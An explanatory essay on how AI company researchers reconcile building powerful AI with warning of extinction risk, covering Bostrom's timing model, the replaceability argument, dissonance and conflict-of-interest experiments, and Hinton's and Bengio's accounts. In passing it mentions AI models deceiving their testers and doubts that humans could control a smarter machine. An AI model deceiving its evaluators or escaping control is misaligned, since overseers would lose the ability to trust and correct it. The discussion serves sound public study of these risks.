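# How AI company researchers reconcile building powerful AI with warning about it

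## The conflict, the usual justifications, and how to recognise a rationalisation

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many of their employees say publicly that such systems could end human life. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to a syndicated article that NDTV published in September 2026. Also in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He was responding to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, but Hubinger stayed at the company. That July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had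 signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The companies continue to train new models, apart from some interruptions after accidents.

Developers make a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers later train it to follow instructions, write software or carry out long tasks. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research is meant to make them less likely to cause harm, including harm their makers did not intend. Much of it concerns alignment, the attempt to make a system do what its developers intend even if it becomes a superintelligence, a system smarter than the sharpest human minds. Coxon did pretraining research, which is capabilities work, so he added directly to the danger he describes. Hubinger does safety research, but lends skill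 and reputation to a company that sells capabilities and adds to that danger.

People in both positions give reasons for continuing, and some of those reasons may be good. A rationalisation is a reason that someone adopts because it supports what they already do or want, rather than because the evidence favours it. A convenient reason is not necessarily a rationalisation, so the reasons themselves have to be considered first.

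### Three justifications

Some people in the industry think that the benefits outweigh the risk. Their argument needs three premises: advanced AI would bring enormous gains in health, wealth and length of life; the chance of catastrophe is low enough to be worth taking for those gains; and waiting would not lower that chance enough to make up for what people lose in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* advanced the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, has since given the most exact version of this argument. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Doing nothing is also dangerous for humanity, since about 170,000 people die every day.

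In his simplest model, Bostrom assumes that the average living person has 40 years left and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has probability x of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would fall to about 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years. When Bostrom adds safety research that reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years or less. It is longest where safety research makes slow but real progress. Where the initial risk is extreme and safety research achieves almost nothing, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

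The size of the risk, the years gained and the pace of safety research are empirical matters, though nobody can measure any of them well. Counting only people now alive is a choice of values, which Bostrom states openly, leaving future generations to later work. Adding up life-years is another. Few people would accept a launch that was certain to kill 96 people in every 100, even if the other four lived for 1,400 years, but the same inequality would approve it because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that humanity might rationally accept a far lower risk, of a few per cent, and raises the concern that selfish actors would accept more. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for haste abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he stands to gain more than most from a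 successful early launch.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, puts the chance that powerful AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify this risk. He thinks even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safer methods. He also says that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

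Another justification is that researchers must build a dangerous kind of system to learn to control it, because some of its faults appear only once it exists. The article on NDTV compares this to a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but cannot really test without flying it. OpenAI's version is "iterative deployment", which means releasing a model, learning from its problems and correcting them in the next one. The argument is strongest when it concerns a specific behaviour that only a capable model can show, such as deceiving its testers. Bostrom also favours moving quickly to a capable system and then pausing briefly before full deployment, under many of the parameter settings in his model.

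This argument rests on the empirical premise that faults in weaker systems give usable warning of faults in stronger ones, and that people survive the faults they are supposed to learn from. Carlsmith doubts this for superintelligence, because he thinks researchers would have to make rapid progress without being able to use trial and error on the failures that matter most. Even if the premise is true, it justifies only as much building as the study requires. It gives no reason to train a stronger model before anyone understands the present one. Bostrom's version of the argument helps only if somebody does pause.

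The third justification, the replaceability argument, is that if I or my company did not build this, someone else would, perhaps less carefully. This depends on several empirical premises. Others must be able and willing to build the same thing at about the same time. The company making the argument must be more careful than they are, even when care costs it money. The harm it does by speeding up the race must not outweigh the benefit of its care. And it must be impossible to reach an enforceable agreement that nobody builds the technology.

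Carlsmith considers this the only viable kind of justification for trying to develop superintelligence. He believes a leading company can do some things better than outsiders can, such as alignment research on the newest models, demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and credible support for regulation. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that one must also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he distrusts any account that relies on the company to act well even when that would cripple its business. He also considers the reply that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by going ahead although all would do better if none did, and that each should therefore refuse. He answers that some competitors say they would go ahead whatever anyone else did, and that one company's refusal would not influence them.

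The argument has weaker forms. Elon Musk said in 2025 that AI was coming whether or not he built it, and that he would rather be "a participant" than a spectator. He assumed that others would build it, but did not say that he would be more careful. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay arguing against the companies on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the remark.

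*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, explains why the argument appeals even to someone who would hate to see humanity die out. Grace imagines a developer whose newest model has a 1% chance of being the dangerous one. Calling off the project would badly damage the developer's career, and the developer does not value humanity's future enough to accept that damage to avoid a 1% risk. If others will deploy something similar anyway, refusing achieves even less. This reasoning explains the developer's conduct but does not justify it, because nearly all of the harm would fall on other people. The companies are also partly responsible for making the first premise true, that others will build the technology anyway, since OpenAI's employees can point to Anthropic and Anthropic's to OpenAI.

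### Four psychological explanations

According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and they try to reduce it. An employee who fears AI can do this by resigning, coming to believe the danger is smaller, or adopting a belief that makes the work seem necessary. Dissonance may therefore still affect employees who say the danger is high, because they may have changed some other belief, such as how careful they think their employer is.

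Motivated reasoning means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours a wanted conclusion. It can begin before someone has decided whether to accept a job offer. *AI virtues* (Hagendorff, 2020) reviews psychological research of this kind and applies it to people who build AI. Hagendorff argues that people mostly judge moral questions by intuition and then reason to justify the judgement. He also describes how money, time pressure and the wish to agree with colleagues can push ethical concerns aside. He drew on studies of people in general and did not measure these effects among AI researchers.

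Albert Bandura's term moral disengagement covers the ways people switch off self-blame. Among the techniques that Hagendorff lists, three closely match the justifications above. People present harm as the means to a higher end, as when the end is a cure for every disease. They attribute responsibility to a larger group, and here that group is the race. They compare their own conduct with something worse, usually a careless rival. Euphemism fits less exactly, though "p(doom)", the field's shorthand for the probability of catastrophe, does put some distance between the speaker and the deaths. Avoiding information about harm fits badly, at least for employees who discuss extinction in public. Coxon had the shifting of responsibility in mind when he asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", in the post that the Hindustan Times quoted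 in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*

Selection can make a group's views differ from other people's without anyone changing their mind, because people with certain beliefs join and stay. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares write in their essay that some people in 2015 already thought aligning a superintelligence might be very hard, and that none of them founded OpenAI.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | Where to look |
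|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | The belief shifts after the choice | The same person's statements before and after joining |
| Motivated reasoning | Welcome evidence passes easily and unwelcome evidence meets hard questions | How someone treats two findings of similar quality |
| Moral disengagement | The person admits the risk and denies responsibility for it | How people describe their own part in the work |
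| Selection | The belief differed before hiring and has not moved since | The views of applicants, and of people who declined or left |

A single survey of employees cannot distinguish dissonance from selection, because either would leave staff more comfortable with the work than outsiders are. Telling them apart requires records over time. Both mechanisms can also operate in the same person.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises another possibility, that many people who talk about extinction do not believe in it the way they believe in looking for traffic before crossing a street. If so, they would have little discomfort to reduce. The two campaigners present this as a guess about other people's minds, and it is hard to check.

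### Four tests

Nobody can directly observe why a person holds a reason, but the reason's history provides some evidence. Four questions help distinguish a rationalisation from a sincere and well-supported reason.

1. Could events have proved the reason wrong? "We will stop if a test shows this ability" could fail in public. "We will stop when it becomes necessary" could not.
2. Did conduct follow when the reason's own conditions were met? Someone who builds only because rivals are reckless should act differently once the rivals agree to slow down.
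3. Do people without the incentive accept the reason? They should know the subject and gain nothing from the answer. Such people are rare, and their disagreement may reflect ignorance of what insiders know.
4. Did the reasons change while the conclusion stayed? New facts can properly produce new reasons, so the question is whether the change followed the facts.

The fourth test needs the most care. Yudkowsky and Soares report that AI researchers now say China would build the technology first if they did not, and object that nobody said this when OpenAI began. This fits the pattern the test is meant to detect, but Chinese competition may have become more plausible since 2015, in which case the new reason would be a response to evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares also ask why people who give this reason so seldom propose a treaty, but that question is about conduct and belongs under the second test.

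Carlsmith's move to Anthropic shows how the tests work on one person, and the result on the first test is mixed. He names some things that could go wrong and how he would respond. If the company prevents him from writing publicly as he wishes, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave, and if he concludes that the job was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and go. His larger claim, that the world is better with Anthropic in it, compares the real world with an imaginary one, so no event could plainly refute it. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, but he doesn't say how anyone would recognise it, even though one reader asked him.

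He wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in the days between the two jobs, which is too early to apply the second test. He had already agreed terms with Anthropic that let him publish on most subjects without its approval. He acknowledged that money could still distort his incentives, and planned to live so that he could afford for the company's shares to lose their value. One reader on the forum LessWrong asked why he was comfortable taking shares at all, when his job might require him to judge further training unsafe.

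Outsiders disagreed about his reasons, though a few forum comments are weak evidence either way. One commenter thought the post read like a full justification for refusing the job and accused him of contorted reasoning. Another, who claimed no personal stake, thought he weighed the objections differently and was inclined to agree.

On the fourth test, his record before he joined counts in his favour. He had published his main views on AI risk years earlier, and he did not soften them for his new employer. He wrote that everyone who works at Anthropic should face the fact that the company might help cause human extinction, which is close to the opposite of moral disengagement. But his post also gives a reason for caution. He says that if his planned work on the character of Anthropic's model Claude does not suit him, other work there might, and that even if Anthropic turns out to do net harm,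 this would not be decisive against working there. His conclusion may be well supported, since he has several independent reasons for it, but he might also hold on to it if every one of them failed.

### Two objections

The first objection is that a motive does not make an argument false. A researcher with valuable shares may be right that a rival would be more reckless, and rejecting the claim because of the shares is the genetic fallacy. The objection is correct. The tests concern only how a person came to hold a reason and whether they act on it, so the truth of the premises needs separate evidence. Motives matter more when outsiders cannot check that evidence. If a company's claim to be careful depends on internal work that only its employees have seen, the public has to decide how far to trust them, and their interest in the answer is a fair reason to trust them less.

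The other objection is that critics, campaigners and people who resign have motives too. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell. The International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* that Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested some of the September warnings could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approached stock market listings. Dissonance should also affect those who leave, since a person who has given up a very large salary has reason to believe that the danger justified the sacrifice. It is easy to accuse either side of motivated reasoning, so the accusation proves little without a record of what the person believed and did over time. Employees who stay usually have more money at stake than critics do, but that cannot settle who is right. The four tests therefore apply to warnings as well. A campaigner who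 predicts catastrophe without giving a date or any sign that would show the prediction had failed does as badly on the first test as a company that promises to stop when necessary.

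## Experiments on belief, conduct and conflicts of interest

Nobody can randomly assign AI researchers to build dangerous systems or to refrain, and then compare what the two groups come to believe. Psychologists have run similar experiments with smaller stakes. They have paid students to contradict their own opinions, reminded doctors of their hardships before asking about gifts from industry, and hired people to advise one side of a sale before asking them for an impartial price. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large enough difference between them afterward comes from the treatment and not from who chose to take part. Much of the evidence that people fit their beliefs to their conduct comes from such experiments, but the most common design recently failed its largest test.

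### One dollar or twenty dollars

Leon Festinger published the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. He and James Carlsmith (not Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who joined Anthropic) tested it in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), which examined what happens to someone's private opinion when they take money to say the opposite.

Their participants were 71 male psychology students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with 12 spools and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The hour served only to give every student the same dull experience, but the experimenter used a stopwatch and took notes as if it were the whole study.

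The experimenter then told each student, falsely, that the study compared students who came to the tasks without any introduction with students who had first heard that the tasks were enjoyable from a hired assistant posing as someone who had just finished. Students in the control group heard nothing more. The experimenter told the others, with rehearsed embarrassment, that the assistant couldn't come, and offered them either one dollar or twenty dollars to take his place and be on call in future. Each student who accepted told a young woman waiting in the next room that the tasks had been interesting and fun. She also worked for the experimenters, and when she said that a friend had called the experiment boring, most of the students assured her that it wasn't. Afterwards an interviewer who did not know which group a student belonged to asked him to rate the tasks, as part of what looked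 like a separate review of the department's experiments.

Festinger and Carlsmith expected the smaller payment to change opinions more. In the theory, a student's knowledge that he called the tasks fun clashes with some things he knows, chiefly that they bored him, and fits with others, such as the money he received for saying it. If D is the total weight of what clashes and C is the total weight of what fits, his discomfort depends on the fraction D / (D + C). With invented values of 4 for D, 1 for C when he is paid one dollar, and 12 for C when he is paid twenty, the fraction is 4/5 for the student with one dollar and 1/4 for the student with twenty. The better-paid student has a good reason for what he said and can go on thinking that the tasks were dull. The other student has barely enough reason, and since he cannot take back what he said, it is easiest for him to change his opinion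 of the tasks.

The ratings matched Festinger and Carlsmith's expectations. On a scale from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting), the 20 students in the control group gave an average of −0.45, the 20 paid twenty dollars gave −0.05, and the 20 paid one dollar gave +1.35. The one-dollar group differed significantly from both other groups. Festinger and Carlsmith also considered whether the one-dollar students had persuaded themselves by working harder at praising the tasks. They had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know what each student was paid judged the recordings. If anything, the twenty-dollar students were slightly more persuasive.

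The interviewer also asked how important the experiment was to science, a question closer to an AI researcher's position. A student who had lied for the experiment could also ease his discomfort by deciding that it was scientifically important. The one-dollar group rated its importance higher than the twenty-dollar group did, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the difference between the one-dollar group and the control group was even smaller.

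Festinger and Carlsmith left 11 students out of the analysis, for reasons such as suspecting the study's real purpose, refusing the money or telling the woman the truth. Seven were among the 27 students offered one dollar, four were among the 24 offered twenty, and none were in the control group. Students who balked were probably among the least likely to change their minds, so leaving them out may have raised the one-dollar average, and in groups of 20 a few people can shift an average considerably.

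Dissonance theory also predicts that very high pay should reduce the pressure on AI researchers to believe their work is safe, because someone who says "I do it for the money" doesn't need that belief. The pressure should be greatest on people who turned down better offers to join a company they believed in. Motivated reasoning, by contrast, would lead very highly paid researchers to believe what suits their employers.

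### Thirty-nine laboratories

Later psychologists mostly varied choice instead of payment. In the usual design, called induced compliance, students write a short essay in favour of a policy they oppose. Experimenters tell some students that they are free to refuse and just tell the others to write it. Students who feel free to refuse cannot explain the essay as following orders, so the theory predicts that their opinions will move further towards the policy. This version is more relevant to AI companies than the original because employees of those companies can resign.

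Two reviews that pooled the published experiments on induced compliance found average effects of 0.51 and 0.81, measured as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) doubted such results because so many of the experiments were small. They based their own project on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had ten people in each group and a much larger effect of 2.40.

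Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and a journal approved the design and the main analyses before anyone collected data. Nearly all the laboratories asked about a rise in tuition fees, which students generally opposed. They told the students that a university committee would read what they wrote. There were three conditions:

- Some students wrote arguments for the fee rise after the experimenter had reminded them that they could refuse, and had asked them to agree aloud and sign a form.
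- Others wrote the same kind of arguments because the experimenter told them to begin.
- The rest, who could also refuse, wrote about other topics that a future committee might look into.

Comparing the two groups that argued for higher fees isolates the effect of choice. Comparing the students who freely argued for higher fees with those who freely wrote about another topic isolates the effect of arguing against one's own view.

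Choice had no detectable effect. Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who had guessed the purpose of the study or were leaving their university, along with some other cases, which left 3,822. On a nine-point scale of support for the fee rise, students with a choice averaged 2.60 and those without averaged 2.66. This difference (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04) was very slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The project had enough participants to detect an effect of 0.20 reliably, so chance is a poor explanation for missing an effect of 0.5 or more. The result also held when the analysis left out students who had ignored the instructions, for example by arguing against the fee rise.

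Students who freely argued for higher fees did end up significantly less opposed to them than students who wrote about something else. Willem Sleegers, one of the two lead authors, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that this result tends to support the theory's core hypothesis.

The result supports the dissonance explanation only loosely. Thinking up arguments for a position can persuade people whether or not they feel any discomfort, which is why Festinger and Carlsmith recorded their students' conversations. The students who wrote about other topics never had to think of a reason for higher fees, so comparing them with the students who did cannot separate self-persuasion from dissonance. The students who argued for higher fees also remained firmly opposed to them, with an average rating of 2.60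 on a scale from 1 to 9.

### Was "low choice" really low?

The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students who were told to write the essay did not feel compelled. When the laboratories asked students how free they had felt to decline, on a scale from 1 to 9, this group averaged 4.44, close to the middle, while the students given an explicit choice averaged 6.50. If both groups felt fairly free, both may have felt dissonance and changed their opinions by a similar amount. That would also explain why writing the essay had an effect and the reminder about choice had none.

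Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free the students said they had felt, regardless of what the experimenter had told them. Students who argued for the unwelcome policy moved towards it only if they reported a high degree of freedom, as the original theory predicts.

Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied on behalf of the replication project. They accept that perceived choice is a reason for some scepticism about their result. But they found nine earlier studies in which low-choice participants had felt even freer than in the replication, and the psychologists who ran those studies still took them as support for the theory. Researchers also have not agreed whether dissonance grows steadily with the sense of choice or appears only above some level.

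They object to the reanalysis because students were not randomly assigned to feel free. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free when writing in favour of them and may also be slower to change his mind, even if dissonance plays no part. Among students who wrote on other topics, those who felt freer shifted in the opposite direction, and it is unclear how the theory would explain that. Pauer and colleagues also did not preregister their analysis. The reanalysis is a good reason to run another experiment in which the low-choice group feels properly compelled, but it cannot replace it.

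The Harmon-Joneses offered other explanations for the failure, including the COVID-19 pandemic, a nervous experimenter in a training video and a short unrelated task that students did before the essay. Sleegers and colleagues point out that people in ordinary life are almost always doing something beforehand, so an effect that a short task can eliminate would seldom appear outside a laboratory. They also ask whether anyone would have mentioned the pandemic if the replication had succeeded.

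There is little reason to trust the older experiments over the new result. Sleegers and colleagues collected about a hundred earlier experiments that used the same kind of essay and found that groups averaged fewer than 17 people. An experiment needs about 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. None of the earlier teams had registered their plans in advance. If journals mostly published experiments that found an effect, the published results could agree with one another and still be misleading.

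Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the theory, since other experimental designs remain untested on this scale, but they object that it allows too many outcomes. People might relieve dissonance by changing their opinion, deciding that the matter is trivial or blaming their discomfort on something else, and an observer can pick whichever fits afterwards. The same objection applies to claims about AI researchers. Suppose one researcher plays down the danger, another plays up the benefits and a third blames the race between companies. If all three count as cases of dissonance, it is hard to say what would not, and the explanation fails the first of the four tests, which is that events could have proved it wrong.

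### *When Prophecy Fails*

Festinger's theory also drew support from outside the laboratory. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), he, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small American group that expected a great flood in December 1954. By their account, when the flood did not come, the most committed members believed more firmly and looked for converts. The case became a standard example of belief growing stronger after events have refuted it.

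*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint responding to the dispute about the replication, cites new archival work on the book and on other prophetic movements. It concludes that cults tend not to survive failed prophecies. The few that do would attract more attention than those that quietly dissolve, which could make the famous pattern look more common than it is.

The preprint also draws on studies of military conscription and of hazing in student fraternities, and concludes that coerced or effortful participation does not produce the expected justification. Conscription is a poor test of the theory, because conscripts have a strong external reason to serve and the theory predicts little change of mind under strong coercion. Fraternity members choose to join, so the finding that hazing does not predict greater solidarity is stronger evidence. None of this shows that people give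 up refuted beliefs easily, but it does remove one of the best-known reasons for assuming that researchers at an AI company would defend a safety plan more fiercely after it failed.

### Physicians and gifts

Dissonance experiments measure whether opinions change, but they provide little evidence about excuses, which are what AI companies and their critics mostly argue about. In *Because I'm Worth It* (2010), Sah and Loewenstein reported a randomised trial of one excuse. Many American doctors accepted gifts from drug companies, and they commonly justified this by saying they deserved the gifts after long and badly paid training.

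The trial included 301 resident physicians, who are qualified doctors still in specialist training. Ninety worked at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh, and 211 were family doctors from many parts of the United States. The invitation described a short survey about quality of life and values and did not mention conflicts of interest. The survey included ten questions about gifts and other dealings with industry among unrelated ones. These ten began with practices that most doctors accept, such as attending company-sponsored courses, and ended with gifts for personal use.

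One group answered these questions first. A second group first answered questions about their working hours, sleep, salary and debts. A third group answered those same questions and then said whether they agreed with a statement that some physicians think stagnant salaries and rising debt justify accepting gifts. The other two groups saw this statement only at the end.

| What came before the questions about gifts | Residents | Found gifts acceptable | Average acceptability (1 to 5) | Did not reject the justification |
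|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 60 | 21.7% | 2.86 | 30.0% |
| Questions about sacrifices | 120 | 47.5% | 3.13 | 31.7% |
| The same questions and the justification | 121 | 60.3% | 3.44 | 47.1% |

The change looks larger in percentages than in averages because opinions were near the middle of the scale, where a shift of about a quarter of a point can move many people from one side to the other. Both steps were still statistically significant, and the answers to all ten questions about gifts moved in the same direction.

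Most residents rejected the justification when asked, though only about 53% did so in the group that saw it early. Sah and Loewenstein counted "neither agree nor disagree" as agreement, so active support was lower than the last column suggests. The reminders and the justification affected residents who rejected the justification most. Those who accepted it found gifts fairly acceptable whichever version of the survey they received. An excuse may therefore influence people who would deny believing it. If so, asking AI researchers whether they find the replaceability argument convincing would not reveal its full influence on them.

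The statement told residents that some of their colleagues thought gifts were justified, so it may have affected their answers by making gifts seem normal rather than by supplying a reason. The trial cannot separate these two explanations, although the questions about sacrifices contained no such hint and still had an effect.

Part of the trial tested how easily people can come to feel unfairly treated. Sah and Loewenstein gave some residents a salary question whose lowest answer covered everything up to $100,000, which put all of them near the bottom of the scale. For others, the highest answer was $50,000 and up, which put nearly all of them near the top. The questions about sleep used scales skewed in the same way. Of the residents whose scales made their situation look worse, 50% described their working conditions as no better than "okay", compared with 37% of the others, although the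 two groups had similar pay and hours.

The trial measured only what residents said was acceptable, within a few minutes of reading the questions. It is good evidence that excuses can change a stated judgement, but Sah and Loewenstein did not observe whether anyone took a gift or prescribed differently, so the trial alone is not evidence about conduct.

### Advisers who gained by being accurate

People with a conflict of interest may say what suits their side while privately believing otherwise. If so, they should be able to give an honest answer when they are paid for accuracy. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran three experiments on this question. Professional auditors took part only in the first and were not paid for accuracy.

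In that experiment, 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms read five difficult accounting cases. Moore and colleagues told half of them to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Auditors on the company's side approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those on the investor's side. The difference was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. There was a similar difference in how the auditors would have valued the disputed items, but it was not statistically significant. The auditors had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction.

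The test of private belief used 112 people who answered newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. They worked in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same information about the company. The buyer and seller announced what they thought it was worth, and the agents advised their clients. Each agent then wrote an estimate that only the experimenter would see. Moore and colleagues told the agents to be as impartial as possible and promised an extra $3 to anyone who came within $3 million of a value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

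The professors put the value at $14 million. Sellers' agents privately estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Some agents received the same fee regardless of the sale and could earn more only by being accurate, but their estimates also favoured their clients. The agents knew their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' value.

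In an experiment with another 112 people, Moore and colleagues gave every agent a fixed fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. The private estimates again differed, at $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents. When offered a bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors', 57% of the agents took it, but only 25% were that close.

Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed their own biased estimates. The bonus was only a few dollars, and a larger one might have made them try harder. But in the experiment that varied how agents were paid, those who earned more if their client got a good price were not significantly more biased in private than those on a fixed fee. With 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of money, and it does not show that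 shares worth millions of dollars are harmless.

It is also unclear whether the agents wanted a particular answer. They had just heard their client's estimate and thought about the company from the client's side, so those thoughts may have come to mind more easily. Their private estimates closely followed their clients' figures, but the role still had an effect after accounting for those figures. Motivated reasoning, strictly speaking, requires a wish for a certain conclusion, but regularly hearing one side's arguments could produce much the same bias. Joe Carlsmith plans to live so that he could afford for his Anthropic shares to lose their value. That would address the financial wish, but not the effect of working every day among people who share the company's point of view.

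### How firm the evidence is

The best-supported claim in these experiments is that taking a side, even an assigned one, shifts what people afterwards say they believe. The large replication found this with essays on tuition fees, and Moore and colleagues found it in private estimates when participants were paid for accuracy. The cause could be discomfort, loyalty or familiarity with one set of arguments.

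Cognitive dissonance theory has weaker support than its fame suggests. Its prediction that people change their minds more when they act freely would apply most directly to employees who could resign, but that prediction failed in by far the largest experiment. A better test might support it, but until one does, nobody can cite dissonance as an established explanation for AI researchers' beliefs.

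The evidence for motivated reasoning is stronger, provided the term means bias towards one's own side. Moore and colleagues found such bias in three experiments with two kinds of participant, but the samples were small and the role of money is uncertain. The only evidence here for moral disengagement is the trial on physicians, and it concerned entitlement, which is not one of the main justifications for building AI. No experiment here tested whether people feel better about causing harm when they cite a higher purpose or a more reckless rival.

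These experiments assign participants at random to remove selection effects, so they cannot show how much selection contributes at a company whose staff all applied to work there.

### From students and physicians to AI researchers

The student experiments lasted a few hours at most, and the opinions concerned dull tasks or tuition fees. An AI researcher may spend years on the work, among colleagues who do the same, with a career and a fortune depending on it. That could make the effects much larger. But AI researchers also know far more about their subject than the agents knew about a fictional company, and outsiders constantly challenge their reasons, which could make the effects smaller. Either difference could matter more, so the experiments can't be used to estimate, even roughly, the size of any bias at an AI company.

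Beliefs about AI risk also differ in kind from those tested in the experiments. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe is a forecast about the world, whereas whether a gift is acceptable is a value judgement, and a student who changes his mind about spools contradicts no evidence. The valuation experiments come closest because they asked for an uncertain figure, but eight professors could supply a standard of comparison for those figures, and no such panel can say what the chance of human extinction is.

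The third of the four tests, whether people without the incentive accept a reason, is a way to find such a standard. The valuation experiments are a reason to take that test seriously, since the agents were poor judges of their own bias and accuracy. The experiments are less useful for the second and fourth tests, which require a record of what people did once the conditions they had named came about, and of how their reasons changed over the years. Each of these experiments ended on the day it measured people's opinions.

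All the findings are also group averages, so they cannot show whether a particular AI company researcher who says the work is justified is biased in the way these experiments describe or reached that view on the evidence. Auditors who imagined working for the company still rejected its accounts 71% of the time, and many residents who read the excuse still called gifts unacceptable.

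## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on why they had not acted sooner

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades developing deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, which trains large neural networks on data. In 2022 and 2023 both came to believe that AI might soon endanger humanity, and both have since explained why they had not acted earlier. Unlike laboratory experiments, their accounts cover years of real work with real consequences. But they described most of their earlier reasoning only after they had changed their minds.

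### Hinton

In 2012 Hinton and two graduate students built a neural network that could identify objects in pictures, and Google later bought his company for $44 million, according to Fortune (2024). He worked at Google part-time for the next decade.

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation between Hinton and Nick Bostrom at a meeting of the Royal Society in London. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton said he could give "the usual arguments", but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This echoed Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the atomic bomb and said that scientists pursue whatever is "technically sweet" and argue about its use afterwards. The reporter then asked whether people could control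 an AI, and Hinton answered that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

In 2015 Hinton already doubted that people could control a superior machine. Later he mainly changed his estimate of when one would arrive. In 2022 he saw what companies could do with much larger systems. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reported that he still considered them inferior to the brain in some respects, but thought they might be "actually a lot better" for some tasks. He had believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and he no longer did. Part of his reasoning was that computers calculate exactly and can pass on what they have learned far faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits a second, so a machine that learned as well as a human would soon overtake humans.

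Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (also reported in Fortune, 2023). Calling this replaceability argument an excuse suggests that it did not fully answer his regret, though he didn't say it was false. His answer in 2015 also suggests that it was never his main motive, since he set the usual arguments aside and named the pleasure of discovery.

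The argument may still be true in Hinton's case, although he would have been harder to replace than an engineer at an AI company today, because few researchers believed in neural networks when he took them up in 1972. The New Yorker attributed the rapid advances after 2010 to more data and cheap processors, which other researchers could also use, and not to any profound theoretical breakthrough.

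Hinton gave up relatively little by leaving Google, since he was 75 and thought it was time to retire. He wrote on Twitter that he left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. But his job had already affected what he said in public. He had not signed either of two recent open letters about the risks of AI because, he said, he did not want to criticise Google or other companies until he had resigned. Since then he has mainly been a public advocate. When someone asked him about safeguards in 2024, he replied, "My advice is to be seventy-six" (The New Yorker, *Are We Doomed*, 2024).

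### Bengio

Bengio was a professor in Montreal, so his case partly shows what happens without a company salary. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he described how his views had changed. He began research in 1986 and for most of his career saw it as pure science, too far from human abilities to have dangerous uses. As industry took up deep learning, he thought more about its effects on society, but he expected them to be good with some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

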